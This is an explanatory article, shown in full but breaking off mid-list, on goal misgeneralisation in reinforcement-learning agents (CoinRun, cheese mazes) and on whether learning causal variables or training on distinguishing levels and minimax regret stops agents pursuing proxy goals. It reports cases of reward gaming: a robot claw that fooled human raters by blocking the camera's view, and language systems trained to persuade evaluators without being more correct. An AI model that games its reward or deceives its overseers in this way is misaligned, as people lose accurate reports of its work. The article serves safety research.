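# Goal misgeneralisation and causal representation learning: whether learning causal variables keeps agents from pursuing proxies for reward

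## Goal misgeneralisation, causal variables and the question that joins them

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward expressed. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more of a number called the reward. Causal representation learning is a separate field that develops methods for recovering, from raw data such as the pixels of an image, the distinct variables that make up a situation and the causal links between them. An agent that misgeneralises seems to have mistaken something that merely accompanied reward for its cause. A method that distinguishes causes from correlates might prevent this mistake, but whether it would is still an open question.

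### The coin and the cheese

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

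The levels otherwise varied a great deal. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games whose levels a program generates, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a handful of routes. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, was a neural network that took in the screen image and output an action. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that makes actions more likely, in small steps, when they turn out better than expected.

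In the test levels, the coin was moved to a random spot that the agents could reach. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent running through a level will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so measuring the coin's influence requires a comparison. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agents missed the visible coin less often than that. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Together, the results suggest that the coin had little influence on the agents, and perhaps none.

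In Langosco and colleagues' second experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Both games correctly rewarded the agents only for reaching the intended goals, the coin and the cheese. The agents instead pursued a proxy, something that correlated with reward in training. Identifying the exact proxy is harder, because "run right" and "get to the tall wall" both describe the CoinRun agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues favoured "run right" only after a further experiment, which also compared the network's actions with its own estimates of value. They also found that placing the coin at random in even a few training levels made the failure much rarer.

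### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

An agent that froze as soon as the coin moved would also fail, but harmlessly. This would be a capability failure, because the agent would not pursue any goal competently in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation. Under their informal definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a reward R′ that differs from the intended reward R.

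To make "appearing to optimise" exact, they borrowed a comparison from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device, in this vocabulary, is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system best described by the function it optimises. Given a trajectory τ, the record of one episode of behaviour, one can calculate how probable it would be if its author were pursuing some reward, and how probable if its author were a mere device. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when the pursuit of rewards explains it better:

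$$\sum_{R'} p(\tau \mid R')\,\eta(R') \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side, which Langosco and colleagues call the agent mixture, is a sum over every candidate reward function R′. Each term is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing R′, multiplied by η(R′), the weight R′ had before anyone saw the behaviour. The right side, the device mixture, is the corresponding sum over every device d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and the inequality holds on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule also gives a ranking of the candidate rewards by how well each fits the behaviour.

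Langosco and colleagues checked the formula in a 20-by-20 grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal and all goals had equal weight. They used rules to generate four kinds of path, rather than training an agent, and calculated both sides. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | −log probability under the agent mixture | −log probability under the device mixture | Probability that the author is an agent |
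|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it stumbles on a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it lies | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison correctly classifies the random walker as a device and the other three as agents. It does not separate the misgeneralising path from the successful one, since both are equally goal-directed, so the low-reward condition is needed to tell them apart. These were also clear cases, chosen in advance. Langosco and colleagues concede that for a large network in a complex game, it is hard to choose sensible weights over reward functions, and the sums soon become impossible to compute. They instead judged the CoinRun agents by where the agents went.

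The other half of the definition, which requires low reward, is even less precise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the definition formalises goal-directedness but doesn't specify what counts as low reward. This hardly matters for an agent that runs past every coin, but readers must judge for themselves whether an agent that collects the coin in two levels out of three has misgeneralised.

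Shah and colleagues proposed a broader definition that covers any learning system and needs no reward function over trajectories. They count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

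Shah's definition adds a condition about capability. Suppose a CoinRun agent ran to the wall because the coin lay on a ledge too high for it to quickly learn to reach. Under Langosco's definition this would still be goal misgeneralisation, but under Shah's it would be a capability failure. The drawback of Shah's definition is that it relies on the phrase "a little tuning", and Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional. Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

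One of Shah's examples shows why it is useful to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected negative reward, scoring well below an agent acting at random.

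All this assumes that an agent's behaviour outside training is consistent enough to be called a "goal". Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested that assumption on 108 agents that had learned, in one or two stages of training, to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which one it reached. A single score per object, fitted to part of the data, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairings, although training had not required the agents to choose consistently. These are toy mazes, but within them the agents behaved as if they had a stable order of preference, shaped by easily learned features of the training objects.

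### The coin, the wall and the reward

A correlation between two variables is spurious, in the sense used here, if it disappears once someone changes one of them independently of the other. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well, though bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. Something else, perhaps economic development, may drive both. Image classifiers also learn spurious correlations. Shah and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph had a ruler in it.

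A causal graph is a way of writing down which links would survive. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or "parent", to its effect. A structural causal model adds a formula for every node,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where PA_i stands for the parents of variable X_i and U_i for chance influences from outside the graph. The sign := means that the right side produces the left, and the formula does not run backwards.

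CoinRun can be drawn as the small causal graph wall → coin → reward ← agent. In the training levels, the formula for the coin's position is "beside the wall", and the formula for the reward is "10 if the agent touches the coin, otherwise 0". An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other formulas unchanged. The test levels intervene on the coin's position, replacing "beside the wall" with "at a random reachable spot". As a result, reaching the wall always coincides with reward in the training levels but is barely associated with it in the test levels.

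The graph also gives a test for what the reward depends on. Moving the coin while the agent and the wall stay in place changes the reward, but moving the wall while the agent and the coin stay in place does not. So the coin's position is a direct cause of reward, as is the agent's, but the wall's position is not.

Schölkopf and colleagues expect most changes in the world to resemble the one in the test levels. Under their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, a small change in the data usually comes from a change in one or a few causal mechanisms, while the rest stay the same. In their weather station example, Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, but altitude lowers temperature in much the same way in both, so a model of that effect learned in one country should also work in the other. Similarly, an agent that had learned how reward depends on the coin could use that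 knowledge in levels where the coin had moved. This is the main reason to think causal methods might help. Langosco and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that learning predictors that stay valid across varied training environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward.

The first of two difficulties is that the training levels fit a wrong causal graph as well as the right one, since they would look exactly the same if reward came from reaching the wall instead of the coin. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about the storks. Without further assumptions, one cannot tell from passively observing two correlated quantities whether one causes the other or a third thing causes both. A reinforcement-learning agent does intervene on its own position by moving, but no move in the game separates the coin from the wall.

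Training lacks a distinguishing case, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner can't reveal that a mouse is heading for the corner rather than the cheese, but a maze with the cheese elsewhere can.

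The other difficulty is that the agent isn't given a causal graph, or even the variables that would be its nodes. It receives pixels, and no single pixel is the position of the coin. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from raw data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the field as assuming that a structural causal model over a few hidden variables generated the data, and as seeking a compact encoding whose parts correspond to those variables. For CoinRun, a successful encoding might hold one number for the coin's position, another for the wall's and a third for the agent's. An encoding whose parts each track one factor is called a disentangled representation. It need not include the causal links between factors, so it may separate coin and wall without recording which of them affects reward. A further question is identifiability, which means that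 the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, up to harmless changes such as relabelling.

### When the reward itself is wrong

In the cases so far, the reward was correct but the policy learned the wrong goal. A spurious correlation can also enter earlier, in the reward itself. For many tasks no one can write down a reward function, so developers train a network on human judgements to predict the reward, then use this reward model to train the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a claw to grab a ball. The policy instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the human supervisors approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes language systems that feedback made better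 at convincing human evaluators their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The report classifies this as goal misspecification, where the goal given to the system is itself a poor stand-in for the intended one, and reserves goal misgeneralisation for cases like the coin.

The two failures can look alike from outside because in each a capable system does the wrong thing. The practical difference, according to Langosco and colleagues, is that the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward that trained it, whereas a policy that exploits a faulty reward scores well. A developer who places the coin at random and watches the reward will notice that something is wrong, and more training on those levels can correct it. The claw would keep receiving approval, and more training with the same reward would reinforce the trick. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly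 that their remedy assumes a reliable reward in the distinguishing cases.

The difference is even clearer for causal methods. An agent that tracked the direct causes of its reward perfectly would collect the coin. Under the claw's reward, the same agent would learn that reward depends on how the scene looks to the camera, and would act accordingly. Its causal knowledge would be accurate, but the result would still be wrong. In that case, any causal repair has to start with the reward model, which must separate what people value from what merely accompanies their approval. Both problems are therefore relevant to whether causal variables help, but success with one is poor evidence about the other.

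It is not always clear whether a real system failed because its developers specified the goal imperfectly or because it generalised badly, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once. Shah and colleagues discuss an ambiguous case involving InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it misgeneralised because its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on these questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

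There are three main answers to whether learning causal variables keeps agents from pursuing proxies. The most hopeful is that an agent which represents the coin and the wall as separate variables, and learns which of them reward depends on, will follow the coin when it is moved away from the wall. A rival answer is that the problem lies in the training data, because no representation can reveal which one matters if the coin is always by the wall, and ordinary training is enough if it sometimes isn't. The most sceptical is that an agent could know that only the coin brings reward and still run to the wall, because knowing what causes reward does not determine what an agent pursues.

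## The case that separating causal variables removes the proxy

The optimistic argument is that goal misgeneralisation is causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something correlated with the right cause instead of the cause itself. Pim de Haan and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for agents that learn by imitating an expert. On this view, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned the wrong source of reward, since the wall, or the right-hand side of the level, was easier to learn than the coin. If that is the whole problem, the remedy is an agent that represents the coin and the wall separately and ties reward to the coin alone.

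### What the agent is confused about

The Atari game Pong provides a simple example of causal confusion. The opponent's paddle follows the ball and is almost always at the same height, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that such an agent will miss the ball once the opponent starts to move differently. An agent that relies on the ball's position and velocity will not be affected by this change.

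Missing the ball looks more like a capability failure than the pursuit of another goal, so causal confusion must be a broader category than goal misgeneralisation. An agent can play badly because it is wrong about which objects are deadly or how far it can jump. The optimists' claim is about confusion over what brings reward. An agent confused only about this would behave like the CoinRun agent, which dodges enemies on its way to the wrong place.

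Such confusion can also come from the agent's own habits. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine through the printer room, but the corridor is shorter, so it rarely sees the printer room unless it has copies to make. Its policy has created a spurious correlation between what it observes and what earns reward, a problem that Suau and colleagues named "policy confounding" in 2024. The robot could break this correlation by going through the printer room on a coffee run, but the CoinRun agent has no comparable option.

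One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments fits the diagnosis less well, because the proxy was an indirect cause of reward rather than a spurious correlate. The agent moved through a maze of keys and chests, where opening a chest used up one key and only opening chests brought reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys affected reward only by letting the agent open chests, but without them it would have earned nothing.

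*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of chain with scurvy. Fruit prevents the disease only by raising a sailor's intake of vitamin C, so vitamin C is a direct cause of the sailor's health and fruit is not. A captain who stocked up on fruit would do well until he bought fruit that had lost its vitamin C. The optimistic argument therefore covers the keys only if it is about direct causes and counts an agent as confused when it treats an earlier link in the chain as the last one. The wall in CoinRun is also an earlier link, because the game places the coin beside it.

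### Why knowledge of the coin should carry over

Suppose an agent has learned that touching the coin brings 10 points. The principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues call it, is the reason to expect this to hold after the coin moves. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. According to the principle, changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Where the game puts coins therefore neither affects how many points a coin brings nor helps predict that number. The variables can still be closely correlated, as the coin and the wall are.

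The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis builds on this principle. Let W be the wall's horizontal position, C the coin's, and Y the position where the agent can collect its reward. The correct causal graph, W → C → Y, splits the joint probability of the three into one factor per mechanism:

$$P(W, C, Y) = P(W)\,P(C \mid W)\,P(Y \mid C)$$

Moving the coin to a random spot changes only the middle factor. An agent that treated the wall as the source of reward would have P(Y | W) in place of P(Y | C), and the same move would change two of its three factors, including the one it uses to find reward. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) lists this modularity as one of the main arguments that causal models are efficient. After a shift, a learner has to adapt only the parts of a causal model that changed, but it would have to retune an entire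 non-causal model.

The same reasoning can also help find the graph. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proposes the Mechanism Shift Score, which counts how many of a graph's conditional distributions change between environments. If shifts are sparse, a low count is evidence for the graph. The correct graph would score one and the wall graph two when the training levels are compared with levels where the coin is placed at random. The two graphs would always get the same score within the training levels, so the method works only if the learner has data from some levels where the coin has moved.

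This argument depends on having the right variables. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and lets a cube fall. Only the positions of the finger and the cube change, but their movement alters many pixels. A shift that is sparse in causal variables is usually not sparse in the raw image, which is why proponents of causal representation learning want agents to learn the variables.

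### The invariance argument

The formal core of the argument is short. Let Z be the list of causal variables in a situation and Z_P the part of that list that directly causes reward. Reward is then some function of Z_P and chance. A policy can be divided, at least in thought, into choosing where to go and getting there. Suppose that the choice of goal uses only the direct causes, so that the goal is h(Z_P) for some function h. Then for any two situations z and z′,

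$$z_P = z'_P \;\Longrightarrow\; h(z_P) = h(z'_P).$$

If the direct causes of reward have the same values in two situations, the agent has the same goal in both, whatever else differs. Moving the wall while the coin stays in place therefore cannot change where the agent tries to go. If the coin moves with the wall, as it would under the training rule, the goal moves with the coin, as it should. The agent must still take walls and enemies into account when choosing its route, because it would not survive the level if it ignored them.

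Schölkopf and colleagues apply the same idea to credit scoring. An applicant can try to raise a score by paying off debt or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, but only paying off debt is likely to improve the chance of repayment. A lender who scores applicants on causal features alone gives them fewer ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a version of this argument as a guarantee. Its policy receives only four "core" features, while the ordinary agent it is compared with receives those four and eight spurious ones. A policy cannot rely on a feature it never receives, so the guarantee holds, but only because the designers had already sorted the twelve features. An agent that has to do the sorting itself needs several things to be true:

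- The reward expresses the intended goal, and the rule that connects it to its direct causes stays the same after training.
- The agent's encoding separates the direct causes from everything else, and still does so in new situations. An encoder that has only seen coins beside walls may fail to locate a coin in the middle of a level.
- The agent has correctly identified which variables are the direct causes.
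- The agent's choice of goal actually uses those variables and no others.
- The function h gives the right goal even for values of the direct causes that never occurred in training.

The argument is weakest on identifying the direct causes, because the training levels give the agent no evidence that favours the coin over the wall. A small calculation shows how much having separate variables can help with this.

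### A coin at 3 and a wall at 10

Suppose an agent predicts the rewarded position with the formula aC + bW, where a and b are learned weights. The correct weights are a = 1 and b = 0. In every training level C = W, so the prediction equals (a + b)C, which is right whenever a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, and more levels of the same kind would not rule out any of them.

If the coin moves to 3 and the wall stays at 10, the prediction becomes 10 − 7a, because b = 1 − a. Formulas with different values of a, which gave identical predictions in training, now give different ones.

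| a | b | Predicted position | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | To the coin |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | To the wall |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Halfway between them |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | As far beyond the coin as the coin is from the wall |

The formula the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some formulas that fit the data over others. Many training methods favour weights with a small sum of squares, a² + b². Among the formulas that fit, this sum is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so an agent trained this way heads for position 6.5, where there is neither a coin nor a wall.

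A preference for using few variables narrows the possible goals from a continuum to two, the coin and the wall. At least one weight must differ from zero, and if only one does, it has to be 1. The coin is the right goal, but the preference does not favour the coin over the wall, and an agent that picked the wall would misgeneralise just as before. The narrowing also depends on penalising the number of variables used. A common substitute, which penalises |a| + |b|, gives the same penalty to the coin, the wall and every point between them, so it would not rule out any of the range from 3 to 10.

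Demanding robustness does not break the tie either. Schölkopf and colleagues describe an objective that judges a predictor g, which predicts Y from inputs X, by its worst expected error over a set of environments 𝓔:

$$\min_{g}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{E}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\big]$$

For a formula that fits the training levels, the squared error is (1 − a)²(W − C)². If 𝓔 includes levels where the coin is away from the wall, only a = 1 makes the worst-case error zero. If C = W in every level, the error is zero for any a. The invariant predictors that Langosco and colleagues suggested would therefore help only if the coin were away from the wall in some training environments.

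### The same preference in mixed coordinates

Suppose the encoding supplies the sum S = C + W and the difference D = C − W instead of the coin and the wall. No information is lost, since C = (S + D)/2 and W = (S − D)/2. The agent now predicts the rewarded position as pS + qD. In training D is always zero and S is always 2C, so p must be 0.5 and q can be anything.

In these coordinates, going to the coin means 0.5S + 0.5D and going to the wall means 0.5S − 0.5D, so each uses both variables. The only one-variable formula that fits is 0.5S, the midpoint between coin and wall, which again gives 6.5. A preference for few variables therefore excludes both sensible candidates and keeps a rule that nobody would want. If the agent may use two variables, every value of q is allowed again. The earlier encoding left only two candidates because it gave the coin and the wall a variable each.

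The preference for small weights leads to 6.5 in both coordinate systems. Apart from a change of scale, switching from C and W to S and D only rotates and reflects the axes, which does not affect which weights are smallest. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) states more generally that a rotation-invariant learning algorithm has the same error on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot use the fact that only a few variables matter to learn efficiently. Such an algorithm would gain nothing from having the coin and the wall separated.

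Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved a broader version for encodings that are linear mixtures of the true variables. If a learner is trained only to find the best fit, and that fit is unique, it makes the same predictions whether the encoding is separated or mixed. Separation matters if the learner is also biased towards using few variables. The correct weights on the encoding are BL⁻¹, where B is the matrix of true weights, most of them zero, and L is the matrix that turns the true variables into the encoding. When L only reorders and rescales the variables, BL⁻¹ has as many zeros as B. When L mixes them, BL⁻¹ may have fewer zeros, and a limit on the number of variables can then exclude the correct weights.

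In linear regressions on simulated data, separated variables combined with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, gave the best predictions when only 5 per cent of the variables mattered and there were very few samples. With more samples, the advantage disappeared. This supports the optimists' claim about efficiency, but it is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralisation, because the theory assumes that all the data come from one distribution. In CoinRun, the distribution changes after training, and more than one solution fits the training data equally well.

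### How many distinguishing cases this saves

With only two variables, separating them does not reduce the number of training levels needed. A single level with the coin at 3 and the wall at 10 adds the equation 3a + 10b = 3, which together with a + b = 1 forces a = 1 and b = 0. The same level is also enough in mixed coordinates.

Separating causal variables can reduce the number of levels a learner needs when there are many possible proxies. Suppose that 16 features of a level, including the coin, always share the same position in training. A learner that allows any weighted sum of the features has 16 unknown weights and one equation, so it needs 15 more independent levels to determine them. A learner with separated variables and a preference for using only one has 16 candidates, and each new level rules out every feature that is not where the coin is. Four levels are enough if each eliminates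 half of the remaining candidates, and one level is enough if it puts the coin apart from all the other features.

Results for more realistic learners follow a similar pattern. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For rotation-invariant learners with a penalty on squared weights, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the worst case.

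A short list of candidates would also help developers choose which levels to build. They can't design a level to separate the coin from a proxy they haven't thought of, but if the agent's variables showed that the wall predicted reward equally well, they would know to build one that separates the coin from the wall. Schölkopf and colleagues consider the objection that a large enough network, trained on enough interventions, would generalise without causal methods. They reply that no one can test in advance whether the training data were diverse enough, and that a learner that uses valid causal assumptions should do better than one that doesn't.

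The arithmetic assumes that the learner fits every training level exactly, but real training tolerates small errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing cases are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can still come close to the highest average reward. One level with a displaced coin among 100,000 might therefore have no noticeable effect on the agent, even if it would be enough in principle to distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Optimists can claim at most that an agent with separate causal variables, and a preference for using few of them, needs fewer distinguishing cases to learn the intended goal, though it still needs some.

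## The case that the training data is at fault

A rival view is that agents learn the wrong goal because their training data lacks cases that distinguish it from the intended one. The goal the CoinRun agent learned fitted every level it had seen, so it did not misread its evidence. According to this view, an ordinary network will learn to go to the coin if the developers add levels where the coin is away from the wall, so nobody needs to extract causal variables from its input.

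### Two rewards that agree in every training level

A short proof shows that the original levels could not have favoured the coin over the wall. Suppose one developer rewards an agent for reaching the coin and another rewards an identical agent for reaching the wall, using the same levels, learning algorithm and random numbers. In these levels, the two rewards agree whatever the agent does, so training produces the same agent in both cases.

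1. Before training, both agents have the same policy.
2. As long as they have the same policy, they take the same actions, see the same screens and receive the same rewards.
3. The algorithm calculates its updates from those actions, screens and rewards alone, so it changes both policies in the same way.

By induction, the agents are still identical when training ends. In a level where the coin is away from the wall, both will do the same thing, so at least one will not do what its developer intended.

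Re-encoding the screen doesn't help, because both developers would feed the encoder the same screens and get the same encoding. A new encoder can change which goal the agent learns by changing the agent's inductive bias, as the aC + bW example showed. But if it produced a coin-seeking agent for the first developer, it would also produce one for the developer who wanted the wall.

This proof requires the rewards to agree even when the agent plays badly. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes only that the two goals have the same optimal policies in every training case. If training can produce any capable agent that is optimal in those cases, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma does not show how often this will happen.

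The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison using a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 between two kinds of ambiguity. The first, representational unidentifiability, is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale of the reward. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is more serious. It arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would require different behaviour in some other situation. Someone watching a person play the training levels of CoinRun could not tell whether the player wanted the coin or the wall. A reinforcement-learning agent has much the same problem. Its developers wrote down the true reward, but the agent learns about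 it only through the levels it plays.

When training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, what the agent does can be quite arbitrary. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The mouse chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. But in Brown and Young's mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. A developer who relied on the network's tendencies to settle the goal would therefore have to know what they were in that particular game.

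### A few displaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. They recorded how often each agent missed the coin and reached the end of a test level, and how often it died or got stuck in the training levels, which would be a capability failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

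This result strongly supports the data view, because the agents still learned from pixels and had no help separating the coin from the wall. It is weaker evidence that they learn efficiently. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, while an ideal learner with a short list of candidate goals might need only a handful.

A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze as the region grew, but to the researchers' surprise, it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

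Once the region is larger than a single square, the cheese is away from the exact corner in a large share of levels, far more than 2 per cent. A likely reason the proxy persists is that it loses little reward in these levels. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese, and "go to the upper right, then look for cheese" works in every training level. The share of levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ therefore matters less than the total reward the proxy loses in them.

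More training may not help if it never makes the agent choose between the two goals. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal object and then on another, and the agents often kept a preference for features of the first. In these runs, each maze contained only the current goal object, so an agent lost no reward by keeping its old preference.

### What the proxy costs on average

A simple calculation shows how weak the pressure against a proxy can be. Let p be the share of CoinRun levels with a displaced coin, and b the chance that an agent running to the wall hits a displaced coin by accident. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin always earns 10. The proxy policy earns 10 in ordinary levels and 10b on average in the others, so its average loss per episode is

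$$10 - \big[10(1-p) + 10pb\big] = 10p(1-b).$$

If p = 0.02 and b = 0.3, for example, the loss is 0.14, or 1.4 per cent of the available reward. But in a level where the coin has moved, the same policy loses 7 on average. Training on the average reward therefore does little to correct a failure that would be serious if most coins were displaced after training.

Domain randomisation, the standard way of training in varied environments, has this weakness. It draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to maximise its average return, where return is the total reward collected in an episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this objective maximum expected value, and their result about rare distinguishing cases applies to it.

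Their theorem scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training. In each of these levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than an amount C. Suppose training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best average return after training by more than βC. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

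In the CoinRun example, the loss in a distinguishing level is 0.7 on this scale. With ε = 0.02, training could stop at the proxy policy if the coin was displaced in at most about 2.9 per cent of levels. If nine in ten levels after training had a displaced coin, the agent would lose 63 per cent of its reward. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better with 2 per cent of coins displaced, so their training was evidently sensitive to small losses.

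### Training where the agent loses most

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average with a worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible expected return V in that level and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The objective they recommend, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy whose average regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ to make it as large as possible:

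$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

The adversary is the part of the training program that selects levels. In the CoinRun example, the proxy policy has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 7 in levels with a displaced coin. The adversary would choose only levels with a displaced coin, raising the agent's average regret from 0.14 to 7. This would happen however rare those levels were to begin with, as long as the adversary could find them.

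Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best average return on every distribution of levels in the given space. In their setting, the policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε whichever levels the adversary chooses. The adversary could have chosen the levels the agent meets after training, so the same bound applies to them. They also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best average return on every distribution is within ε of the minimax optimum.

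The guarantee holds only if the levels the agent meets after training belong to the space that the adversary searches, the developers can train the agent in them, and the reward is correct there. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret. If the levels it finds fall somewhat short of that maximum, the bound loosens in proportion.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything relevant. Two levels might look the same to the agent but require opposite actions, so every policy has some regret in at least one of them. The adversary could concentrate on such pairs, leaving the agent with no incentive to improve in levels where its regret was already lower.

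A policy with small regret is not necessarily safe. Marklund and colleagues argue that comparing an agent with the best possible performance cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They suggest also comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent that misses a few coins still leaves the developer better off than having no agent would, but in another task the same regret could mean that the agent had done damage.

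Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an adversary that chose the levels where the agent earned least, and it filled its collection with unsolvable mazes. In one of their games, under most training distributions, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the selected mazes, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes the adversary started from. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is zero, so no policy has any regret there.

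### Results in three small mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simplified versions of Langosco's games, each played in a 13-by-13 maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy was to go there.
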